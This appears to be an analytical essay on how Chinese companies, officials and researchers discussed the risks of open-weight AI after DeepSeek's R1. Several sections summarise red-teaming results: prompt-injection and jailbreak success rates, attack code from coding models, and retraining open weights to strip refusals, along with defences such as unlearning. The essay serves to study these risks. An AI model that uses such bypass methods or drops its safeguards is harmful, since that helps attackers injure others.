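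Yang Zhilin, the founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, made a similar shift and explained it more fully. In a March 2024 interview quoted by the Takshashila Institution, he said that closed models would "definitely be better" in the end because they attract talent and capital. He said that open release was for laggards, and that if he had a leading model, it would probably be irrational to give it away. By August 2025 his company had released the weights of its own leading model, Kimi K2. When an interviewer asked whether this came from belief or market tactics, Yang said it was a mixture. He did not think open release improved the underlying model, but he said it could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2.

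Yang also worried about AI. In June 2024 he said that a model might develop intentions of its own, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. But when he argued against giving away a leading model three months earlier, his reasons were talent, capital and competition. He held both concerns before R1 and does not seem to have connected them.

Li and Yang stopped arguing for closed models soon after DeepSeek became a national hero. But they had never argued that open models were dangerous, so their change of mind removed no warning about risk from the debate. Patriotic feeling may have made the change easier for Baidu, which had been on the losing side of the argument, but the company had sufficient reason to change anyway because customers now had a strong free alternative to its product.

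The debate may still have narrowed. When leading companies sell closed models, regulators and journalists regularly hear reasons to keep weights private, even if those reasons are selfish. A safety argument for limiting release would have had powerful commercial allies in 2024, but far fewer by the summer of 2025.

### Critics of the celebration

Some people objected to the mood. Zheng Yongnian, dean of the public policy school at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, warned against "excessive nationalism" in February. He thought DeepSeek deserved the tributes, but that a populist mentality would not help China develop AI. According to the Korea Times, he listed things DeepSeek had not changed: China still could not make advanced chips, and its data was "isolated", partly because of the "limited openness of the internet". That last remark comes close to criticising censorship,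 and Zheng made it on a social media account that his university runs. In *DeepSeek Falls Short of Shaking the De Facto U.S.-China AI Landscape*, published by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, a commentator with 40 years in Silicon Valley granted that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with the United States but found the overall landscape "largely unchanged".

Both writers worried about complacency. Zheng blamed the government's AI rules for driving talent abroad and wanted them relaxed, so he was arguing for nearly the opposite of caution. His post shows only that a prominent adviser could criticize the celebration in public.

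The sharpest warnings came from companies that sell cybersecurity. In an editor's note opening the February 2025 issue of Qi An Xin's monthly magazine, Li Jianping criticised the rush to install DeepSeek. Qi An Xin (2025) had scanned the internet for large models that organisations were running themselves, and found that 88.9 per cent were "running naked", with no check on who could use them. A stranger could read their data, interrupt the service or delete the model. Li also linked the low training cost of DeepSeek's model to too little investment in safety, which he said left it open to misuse. In the tests he cited, the model failed to resist 86 per cent of attacks that slip hidden instructions into a prompt, and produced offensive, discriminatory or otherwise harmful text in 68 per cent of cases.

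This is strong language about a national hero, and it appeared about a month after R1's release. Qi An Xin was not an outsider, since its chairman, Qi Xiangdong, had attended the private-enterprise symposium in the same month. The magazine reported his impressions of it. But the magazine had a small audience. The company printed 4,500 copies and marked them as internal material for its staff. The same issue also carried a long article that praised R1 and suggested that open source might be the future of AI, and an announcement that Qi An Xin had built DeepSeek into one of its security products.

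Another security company, NSFOCUS, published a warning in English, *Hidden Dangers of Security Threats in the Tide of DeepSeek* (2025), on 19 February. The first paragraph recommends NSFOCUS's own scanning tool. Businesses like these profit from alarm, which makes their figures less reliable. The profit motive also gave them a reason to test how much criticism of DeepSeek was acceptable, and they evidently thought a good deal was.

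The unprotected servers that Qi An Xin found endanger the organisations running the model, and a password would fix the problem. The usual case against releasing weights is that someone could download a model, deliberately remove its refusals and use it to harm others. A password would not prevent this. Li's complaint about weak safeguards is closer to that concern, because a model that is easy to trick will also help criminals. But it applies equally to DeepSeek's own app, and Li drew no conclusion about whether DeepSeek should have published the weights.

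Academic caution had a similar gap. In the *E-Government* collection that carried Qiu's praise, He Zhe, a professor at the Central Party School, asked for laws on where people may use general-purpose AI and what they may connect to it, but not for limits on releasing models. His examples were robot dogs and even a tree that talks to passers-by and is cleverer than they are. He wanted regulators to treat such novelties carefully, case by case, and he also welcomed the new Chinese models as cheap and efficient. A professor at the Party's own school could evidently ask for restraint in the use of AI while discussing DeepSeek.

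### Official warnings about DeepSeek and AI

Government bodies issued warnings while the celebration continued. In February, Hunan province banned hospitals from using AI to generate prescriptions, The Star reports. On 1 March the national vulnerability database (CNVD) published an entry on Ollama, a free program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own computer. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025) explains that Ollama did not require a login by default, so a remote attacker could steal the model, feed it false information or use up its computing power. The entry names DeepSeek as an example and offers no detailed fix. According to Qi An Xin's March issue, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform also warned about phishing attacks on organisations running DeepSeek locally. The same issue called AI security a focus of that month's "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature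 and its main advisory body, and passed on experts' advice to end the "blind" rush to adopt AI.

China Media Project found that a report by the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, on its legal plans for 2025 used DeepSeek to illustrate the new dangers that AI can create. Xi told a Politburo study session in April that AI could bring unprecedented risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Within three months of R1's release, journalists and scholars had plenty of official statements they could cite to defend an article on the dangers of AI.

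The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, made AI a regular theme that summer. In July it warned that criminals or hostile groups could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" for spreading disinformation and stealing data (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). On 5 August it warned that training data poisoned with false or biased material could damage both economic development and national security (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025). State media spread the message. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Lan asked whether AI was becoming a double-edged sword (*From technology myth to security alarm*, 2025).

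Poisoned data is connected to open weights because anyone who downloads a model can train it on bad data and pass on the altered copy under a familiar name. But the ministry was writing about the quality of the information that goes into AI, and its later statements became more political. In December it warned about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives", according to a China Media Project (2026) article on how Chinese officials came to describe "AI poisoning" as an ideological threat.

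The ministry had already warned in October 2024, before R1, that AI tools could leak sensitive information and spread rumours, the Global Times reported. R1's success therefore did not stop China's most security-minded ministry from talking about AI risk, and it may have done so more often afterwards. It still talked mostly about leaks, lies and foreign influence.

Penalties for raising the risks of open-weight AI would be the clearest sign of a taboo, but none are known. No leaked propaganda instructions about DeepSeek or deleted posts about the risks of its open weights have come to light. This is weak evidence against a taboo, since censors rarely announce their work and few people may have tried to publish such posts.

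A later episode suggests that unwelcome remarks about DeepSeek could spread widely. In July 2026 a supposed transcript of a meeting circulated online, in which Liang discussed China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not confirm that the transcript was genuine. Chinese outlets such as Yicai still reported on it, even though it contradicted the story that Hu and others had told in early 2025. A few days later DeepSeek suspended a funding round, partly because the reports had frustrated Liang. The known consequences came from the company, and the remarks were about chips rather than the risks of open-weight AI.

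### The state guards its asset

In March 2025, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, an article by Osawa and Liu in The Information, reported that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some researchers to go abroad without permission. It cited three people familiar with the company. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The phrase "national treasure" is the journalists' own. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the authorities told headhunters to leave DeepSeek's employees alone, and that some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets.

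Accounts differ on who ordered the travel restrictions on DeepSeek employees. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the measures to the government but says that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, collected the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves the question open. By May 2026 the practice had spread to other private AI companies, which were asking senior researchers for their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

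The state later bought a share of DeepSeek. Liang had refused outside money for years. Lazarus (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that the first outside investment came from the Chinese government. The funding round closed in June 2026, having raised $7 billion from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national fund for the AI industry. Fan and Li report that Liang promised at least one group of investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models.

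Officials guarded the researchers, whose passports were locked up, but did not restrict the weights, which anyone in the world can download. The researchers know things the weights don't contain, including the training data, the failed experiments and the plans for the next model, and a rival company would pay well for all three. Officials were protecting China's lead, and they do not appear to have regarded the published weights as dangerous.

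The restrictions could still have narrowed the debate. Researchers who need permission to travel will meet fewer foreign colleagues, and anyone who may hold state secrets has good reason to say little about a model's weaknesses. So the people who know most about what DeepSeek's models can do are the least free to discuss it. Secrecy about an asset would have the same effect if DeepSeek had kept its models closed.

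### Were chips and profit more important than pride?

Open release may have been popular after R1 because it was useful, with pride playing little part. Chinese companies lacked advanced chips and wanted customers, and open models helped with both problems.

One version of the argument is that companies publish their weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. A developer trains a model once, but every query takes more computing, so a company short of chips can publish the weights and let others pay for the hardware. The Takshashila Institution tested this by looking at which companies were most open. If scarcity were the reason, the companies with the fewest chips should have published the most. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, published more than anyone, while several small start-ups first tried to sell access to closed models. Meta released its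 Llama models too, though no export controls applied to it. Takshashila also cites reports that Chinese cloud providers had more capacity for running models than they could use.

This is a fair objection to the theory, but it doesn't refute it. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it earns money when people run its free models on its servers. Because Alibaba has this separate reason for openness, its example is weak evidence of how a chip shortage affects a company without a cloud business.

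In late January 2025 DeepSeek restricted new registrations, which some observers took as a sign that it had run out of chips. The restriction is weak evidence of a shortage. Takshashila attributes it to poor planning for a sudden wave of users. On its status page, DeepSeek blamed malicious attacks, and Qi An Xin recorded at least two networks of hijacked computers taking part in them. Both causes may have contributed, and both were temporary.

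The shortage of high-end chips also limits training, and the Carnegie Endowment mentions that it may have delayed DeepSeek's next model. When companies publish their work, their competitors can skip experiments that others have already run. Colville and colleagues note, for instance, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 built on DeepSeek's published architecture. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, compared the Chinese companies to a study group and said that they share because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis". A chip shortage can therefore make openness valuable to the whole industry, even if no single company publishes its weights for that reason.

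The commercial motive has better support. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for computing, and the company's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September quarter of 2025. Yang's account of Kimi K2 also suggests a commercial motive.

Neither explanation can by itself account for a turn in February 2025, because both conditions already existed in 2024, when Li and Yang were still defending closed models. The American chip controls dated from October 2022, and cloud companies could already have profited from free models. R1 changed the competition. Once a model that good was free, a closed model of similar quality became hard to sell, whether or not anyone in China felt proud, so profit is enough to explain why companies turned.

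Takshashila suggests that worldwide admiration for R1 delayed any official move to restrict model weights, because leaders saw that open models brought China influence abroad. It cites no document or official to confirm this, though the idea fits Beijing's later promotion of open models. If so, leaders would have weighed the risks and benefits of open release and found that the benefits had grown. Their expert advisers could have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, rather than out of fear of seeming unpatriotic.

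Profit explains much less about the commentators. Qiu had no model to sell when he compared DeepSeek to a hammer, and a newspaper can point out that open models are cheap without calling closed AI "hegemonic". In some texts, the motives cannot be separated. Writing in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal, the software researcher Wu brought together chips, customers and national success in a summary of DeepSeek's method: making up for weak hardware with good software, winning users through open source and putting the wider community of developers first.

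Zheng's position is easier to interpret, because he openly disliked the patriotic mood. He wanted open source to become national policy because many Chinese companies had built products on Western open-source software and kept the results to themselves, which he thought held back their technology and would eventually leave them behind. So at least one prominent supporter of open models in February 2025 had reached his view while arguing against the nationalism that is supposed to have protected such models from criticism.

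## Fu Ying's defence of open models in Paris, February 2025

Three weeks after the release of R1, the retired Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and a Canadian computer scientist disagreed in public about whether open models are safe. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to London who later founded Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how she led work in 2019 on a set of principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. In March 2024 she signed the Beijing "red lines", one of which forbids AI systems to help people develop weapons.

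The scientist, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and led the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 survey of the evidence on AI risks. Few people in China were better placed than Fu to voice doubts about open weights, because she was senior and well connected, and Bengio, beside her, had just raised the subject.

### The exchange

Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio met on 10 February 2025 (some accounts say 9 February) at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu began by thanking Bengio for his "very, very long" report. She said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages and she hadn't finished it. She also said developers in China move faster than in the West, "but it's full of problems".

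Fu argued that building AI on open-source foundations was the most effective way to prevent it from causing harm. Openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", she said, whereas "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". The audience would have understood "the giants" to mean the big American companies.

Bengio objected that open source also lets criminals misuse the technology. But he conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

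These positions are compatible, because Fu was talking about unintended faults and Bengio about deliberate misuse. Someone who accepts both points still has to decide which effect is larger, and the published accounts do not record either speaker trying to do so.

### What inspection can and cannot do

Fu's argument works well for ordinary software. A programmer can read the code, notice a mistake and publish a correction. A model's weights are harder to inspect, because nobody can look at billions of numbers and see that they will produce bad medical advice. DeepSeek also did not release R1's training data, so outsiders can't check what the model learned from.

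Researchers can still learn a lot by running an open-weight model. With the weights, they can test it as often as they like without asking the company or revealing what they are looking for. They can study the activity inside the model, or fine-tune it to see how easily that removes its safeguards. They also know that the model stays the same between tests, whereas a company can change a closed model without telling anyone. This helps with unreliable answers, bias and weak refusals, and it supports Bengio's concession.

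Solving problems is harder than detecting them. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin. If the model is closed, the company can block the phrase on its own servers and protect every user the same day. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version. A hospital will probably install it, but a poisoner can keep using the old version and may learn the phrase from the researcher's report.

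Inspection helps least against deliberate modification. When someone removes a model's refusals, there is no hidden fault to find, because the model is doing what its new owner wants. Tests can show how much the model would help him, and the authorities can prepare, but they can't take back his copy. Chinese state media were willing to mention this risk. In an August 2025 article praising China's open-source policy, China Daily reported that some AI safety experts feared people with malicious intent would modify advanced models.

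Openness has mixed effects on the risk of loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes. Researchers with access to a model's internals may notice signs of deception sooner, but nobody could switch off every copy of an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

Outsiders can also inspect a model that hasn't been published. Singer and colleagues describe how the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI, work with companies to test their models for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, among other things. This loses some of the benefits of openness, since the testers need the company's cooperation and the public has to trust the testers. But it provides part of what Fu wanted without giving criminals the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, so Fu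 exaggerated when she later described some companies' models as completely opaque. Her claim is easier to defend if she meant that these companies choose what outsiders see.

Her argument is therefore strongest for models whose main dangers are accidents, and it weakens as models become more useful to criminals.

### How the wording changed

In the Chinese version of her remarks, Fu limits her defence of open source to "the present stage" (现阶段), which leaves room for a different view as models improve. This version appears in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), an account of her visit that her own centre published on 15 February. The English version, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), omits the time limit. Both versions include Bengio's warning about misuse and Fu's acknowledgement that open source has risks.

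On this point, Fu was slightly less guarded in Chinese than in English. If patriotic pressure at home had been holding her back, she would probably have been more guarded in Chinese. The difference is weak evidence, because it may only reflect a loose translation and "the present stage" is a common phrase in Chinese official writing. Her admission of risk is better evidence, because it appears in both languages.

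Fu repeated this defence in her own article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran it on 12 February, and CISS posted it on 21 February. She wrote that open source "carries risks" but in practice helps people find vulnerabilities sooner. She reported Bengio's concern about misuse by "bad actors" but did not answer it, and she thought secrecy "more concerning". She named no specific risk of open models herself.

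State media left out more. CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power* (2025), which the state broadcaster took from Xinhua, includes her praise of open source and her complaint about opaque models. It omits both her admission that open source has risks and Bengio's objection. It does mention the risks of AI in general, including the possibility that AI could "beat humankind".

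This is the clearest sign of narrowing in the episode, because CGTN's foreign readers got an endorsement of open source instead of the argument the audience in Paris had heard. The cause is less clear. An editor may have wanted to protect DeepSeek's reputation or to shorten a long speech, or Xinhua may have worked from a prepared text that didn't cover the exchange with Bengio. CISS's public Chinese page contained everything CGTN left out, although a research centre's website has far fewer readers than Xinhua.

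### Had Fu changed her mind?

No statement by Fu about open models from before 2025 is known. The closest is a speech she gave in Beijing in November 2019, at a session with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In her notes, she said AI research had always depended on scientists around the world "sharing ideas, and building on each other's work". She also listed "open collaboration" among the principles that a Chinese government committee had adopted that year. These remarks support scientific exchange in general, which is compatible with wanting to keep the weights of a dangerous model private.

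Fu is also not known to have called for closed models after signing the red lines in 2024, so her defence of open models in Paris did not reverse any known warning. Her argument wasn't new in China. Zhang Hongjiang had made it on the Beijing panel in March 2024, as had Xu and Castro's anonymous interviewees that spring.

DeepSeek's R1 affected what people asked Fu about. Xinhua mentioned DeepSeek as one reason for the debate over open source. In *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a news report on the panel, Zhao used DeepSeek as the example to introduce Fu's argument. Without R1, Fu might not have discussed open models in Paris.

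She was also speaking as a diplomat. In the CISS version she attributes the case for openness to Chinese scholars and companies, and the Chinese text contrasts openness with the opaque models of large firms in "some countries". Elsewhere in her remarks she accuses the United States of trying to block China's technological progress. Defending openness let her describe China as the more cooperative power at a time when its best-known model was open.

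Fu most likely used an existing Chinese argument for diplomatic purposes, though she may also have believed it. It would be a mistake to treat her as a critic whom R1 had silenced, but we also can't tell from her case how R1 affected people who did have doubts.

A later essay suggests that Fu's reasons for favouring openness were partly about power. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, which is undated but mentions a document from September 2025, she wrote that open-source models were "helping to restrain monopolistic control". She also summarised a warning by Kissinger and his co-authors that AI programs can run on any networked computer, which makes international oversight very difficult. She did not mention that open weights make this problem worse.

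Other Chinese speakers went further in treating foreign caution as political. Asked about technology sharing that week, the economist Yao Yang complained that Italy had banned DeepSeek, and he called such measures the "securitizing of technology", China Daily (2025) reported. If Chinese experts come to see safety objections as a pretext for holding China back, a colleague who raises them may seem to be helping the other side. Yao was criticising foreign governments, though, over the use of a Chinese product abroad.

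### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Another group of Chinese experts, who had come to Paris to talk about safety, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event. They described it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, unlike the English name. Fu told the panel that China already had many institutes and that a network would let all of them take part.

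Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both linked to the industry ministry

Some of these members test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on making hazardous chemicals. The association itself did not appear to test anything when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its leaders credibly claimed official backing, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. CCID had little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been there to speak for industrial development.

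Preparations for the association began well before R1. Chinese panellists at a conference in June 2024 liked the idea of a national institute, and in September the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one the association later adopted. The launch is therefore poor evidence that R1 made anyone more cautious. But the organisers went ahead while DeepSeek was the main topic of conversation at the summit, and Chinese state media covered the association extensively, so the celebration of DeepSeek had probably not made AI safety an embarrassing subject.

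The government was sending similar signals. At Davos on 21 January, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, compared AI safety to a car's brakes and warned against reckless international competition. A national emergency plan released on 25 February listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, and three days later Xi Jinping raised it at a Politburo session on public security. Singer and colleagues conclude that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks in the months after R1's release, while pushing harder for economic growth from AI.

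None of these accounts describes the association taking a position on open weights. The association gave Chinese experts a respectable place to discuss catastrophic risk, but they could do so without asking whether some models should stay closed.

### A worldwide change of mood

Fu may simply have been reflecting the mood of the summit, where a speaker of any nationality might have stressed the advantages of open models. The earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, had focused on safety. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity instead. President Macron warned that countries which regulate before they innovate will have no innovation of their own, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The drivers of AI's future*. Within days, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute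 the AI Security Institute.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who attended, gives three causes for the change: French ambition, the open-source movement and DeepSeek's breakthrough. If he is right, DeepSeek's success contributed to both the mood in Paris and the celebration in China. R1 could have made openness more popular abroad, and foreign approval could then have strengthened enthusiasm in China.

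Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who attended the summit, told the Global Times that DeepSeek was not on the official agenda, but experts from the United States, India, the Middle East and Africa kept bringing it up and praising its open-source strategy. She said foreigners at earlier meetings had worried about the safety and misuse of Chinese AI, but now treated China as a competitor worthy of respect. A Chinese expert who heard this praise might have come to favour open release more because foreign colleagues made a good case for it. But the newspaper presented the interview as a story about China winning respect, so the praise also fed national pride.

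Chinese experts did not entirely follow the summit's turn away from safety. Singer and colleagues observe that when France and India announced their own safety institutes in January, neither country mentioned the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. The Chinese association, by contrast, kept catastrophic risk at the centre of its work. This suggests that R1 had not made Chinese experts unusually reluctant to talk about danger.

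Either pride or the international mood could explain Fu's approval of open weights. Bengio raised the risk of misuse in the same room, so the mood alone did not stop people from mentioning it. But he had just led a major report on AI risks and had no Chinese reputation to protect. A retired Western diplomat with a general interest in AI would be a fairer comparison, and might well have sounded like Fu.

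## Chinese safety research on DeepSeek's models

In the month when Fu Ying defended open models in Paris, engineers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, published a paper about "significant safety deficiencies" in DeepSeek's models. Researchers from a Beijing university, a cybersecurity company and two other institutions published a harsher study in March. Researchers in China could therefore publish negative findings about R1 under their own names, even when enthusiasm for it was at its peak. Neither group discussed whether DeepSeek should have kept the weights private.

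### China Unicom's test in Chinese

Foreign researchers had already tested R1's safeguards in English. A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent it 50 harmful requests, and it blocked none. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examined how R1 and its predecessor V3 behaved in Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's models with CHiSafetyBench, which follows the government standard that puts "core socialist values" first. One part uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a model recognises risky content. In the other, evaluators ask the model risky questions and record how often it refuses and how often it produces something harmful. For comparison, they also tested ten other Chinese models from the Baichuan, ChatGLM, Qwen and Yi families.

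On the multiple-choice questions, V3 came sixth of the twelve models, with 84.17 per cent correct, and R1 came ninth, with 71.41 per cent. (The paper also gives R1's score as 71.14, but only 71.41 fits the gaps it reports between models.) The best model, an older one from Alibaba, got 91.13 per cent. R1 had the lowest score on violations of values and got only half the questions on discrimination right. DeepSeek's models also refused risky questions less often than any of the others. V3 refused 59.83 per cent and R1 67.60 per cent, while the highest rate was 77.71 per cent.

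These results are less alarming than they look, because the evaluators judged most of the answers the models should have withheld to be harmless. In the refusal test, R1 gave no harmful answers and V3 gave them in 0.43 per cent of cases. R1 also had the best multiple-choice score in one of the five areas, the security requirements for specific services.

Some of the questions test political loyalty. One describes a man who posts "evidence" that Ren'ai Reef, which both China and the Philippines claim, belongs to the Philippines, and asks whether he is inciting separatism. V3 answered no, which Zhang and colleagues marked as a mistake. Few people outside China would call a model unsafe for that answer. Most would be more worried by another of the paper's examples, in which V3 suggested bribery as a way to approach government officials.

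Zhang and colleagues do not explain why DeepSeek's models did badly, and they don't blame open release. They credit DeepSeek's open-source strategy with spreading AI technology and say it has "broken the monopoly of closed-source models". Their test could not have shown that openness makes a model less safe, because all ten comparison models also had open weights. They recommend no limits on release and hope their results will help improve the models.

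The researchers also warn more than once that their results may be biased or incomplete. These warnings probably don't reflect nervousness about criticising a national hero, since the abstract cites the Cisco result, the most embarrassing number available.

### The March comparison of seven Chinese models

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) were blunter in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They worked at Beihang University in Beijing, the AI security lab of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They wrote 3,100 test questions in Chinese and English, based on the same government standard, and measured the share of answers that were unsafe. Two language models, one American and one Chinese, did most of the judging, and people checked samples of the models' judgments.

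The table gives the average share of unsafe answers in Chinese across four of the standard's five categories. Ying and colleagues left out the fifth, reliability in specialised services such as medicine, because judging it takes expert knowledge.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | closed | 3.6 |
| Hunyuan-turbo | Tencent | closed | 3.9 |
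| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | closed | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | open | 9.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | ByteDance | closed | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek | open | 22.5 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | Alibaba | open | 26.6 |

When the same risky questions were asked in English, V3's average rate of unsafe answers rose only to about 13 per cent, but R1's nearly tripled to 62 per cent.

Ying and colleagues then disguised 1,000 of the questions, using known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. V3 gave unsafe answers 95 to 100 per cent of the time in many categories. R1's rate was slightly lower, typically 80 to 90 per cent in Chinese, while Tencent's Hunyuan averaged only 1.9 per cent. Ying and colleagues report that V3's risk was on average 66.8 per cent higher than that of the other Chinese models that do not write out their reasoning. They almost certainly mean percentage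 points, since they report the other gaps in the paper that way.

The researchers suggest that V3 did so badly because DeepSeek's cheap training method neglected safety. For R1, they blame the exposed reasoning, which they think gives attackers more information to use. Both explanations are guesses. The researchers did not hide R1's reasoning to see whether its score improved, and if exposed reasoning were the main problem, R1 should have done worse than V3 on the disguised questions as well.

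Ying and colleagues do not include open release among their explanations, and they never compare open with closed models. The four closed models in the table gave unsafe answers about 8 per cent of the time and the three open ones about 19 per cent. Critics of open release could have cited these figures, but the argument would have been weak because two of the three open models are reasoning models and ByteDance's closed model did worse than V3.

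They were also critical of DeepSeek's other models. Its image generator, Janus-Pro, produced unsafe pictures for 43.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 39.9 per cent for the Western model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and generated fake news photographs of Donald Trump's arrest. A DeepSeek model that interprets images seemed safe, partly because it often failed to understand the question and replied with gibberish, which the judges counted as harmless.

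The paper ends with a call for "thorough pre-deployment testing", stronger safeguards and common benchmarks. This resembles the safety certification that Zhang Hongjiang proposed in 2024, but it is weaker, because Ying and colleagues don't propose requiring models to pass the tests or limiting their release.

### Bad scores and the case for closed weights

Both papers measured how the models behave as DeepSeek released them, but neither tested how easily someone with the weights could retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Ying and colleagues cite another team's study of such retraining on DeepSeek's models, but only as one of several narrower studies before their own.

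Poor safeguards can weaken the argument for keeping weights private. Suppose a criminal puts 100 disguised questions to a closed copy of V3 and gets the answers he wants to 95 of them. Owning the weights could give him at most five more. With a model like Hunyuan, whose safeguards failed in about two of 100 attempts, the weights could give him up to 98 more. The marginal risk of open release is therefore greatest for a model that can provide dangerous information and has good safeguards. However, DeepSeek could later repair a closed model's safeguards, and owning the weights would then give the criminal a much larger advantage.

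Other Chinese engineers did study how outsiders might misuse the weights. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, which covers papers from June to September 2025, describes a defence for open-weight models from South China University of Technology. The researchers train the model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when asked about a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to give dangerous answers, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and is of little use to him. In their tests, this defence worked better than earlier methods.

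A team from Peking University and Tsinghua tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Most methods for doing this only suppress the knowledge, and further training can bring it back. The team reported that their method removes it permanently. In August, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published a paper on reducing the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards.

These researchers openly assumed that people would download Chinese models and retrain them for harmful purposes, which is the central worry about open weights. They published this about seven months after R1, without any known trouble. They proposed a way to make open release safer, and if it works well enough, nobody needs to withhold model weights. But a method that outperforms others in a laboratory may still fail against an attacker who has read the paper.

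### A state-affiliated think tank tests coding models

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, came closer to an official warning. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source models that write computer code. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. CAICT published the full results in a safety report on 24 November.

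Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low, and one as "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced ways of getting round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT warned that such models could enable large cyberattacks that need no human operator.

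Other Chinese researchers were less worried at the time. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and its partners built a more realistic hacking test with several computers and working defences. The seven frontier models they tested could exploit some simple weaknesses, but none got past the defences. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. Both findings could be right, because a program that works in a simple test may fail against a protected network.

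CAICT's evaluation is unusual because it covered only open models, and CAICT helps write national standards. But Concordia AI's account mentions neither a proposal to restrict the release of high-risk models nor a comparison with closed models.

Ding also found that most of the results were anonymous and that the two high-risk models were not identified. If the ratings had been assigned at random, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the two was DeepSeek's. CAICT did name R1 when it reported a milder problem. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6 per cent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. But when CAICT found that attempts to manipulate a model had tripled its rate of harmful output, it described the model only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

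That model may have been R1, but several Chinese companies released reasoning models that year. The anonymity protected Alibaba and Zhipu as much as DeepSeek, so patriotism is not the obvious explanation. CAICT depends on companies to take part in its tests, and a company that expected to be named beside a bad result might stay away. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models and promised certificates and publicity. Whatever the motive, a journalist who wanted to write that a particular open model was dangerous would have found little evidence in the report.

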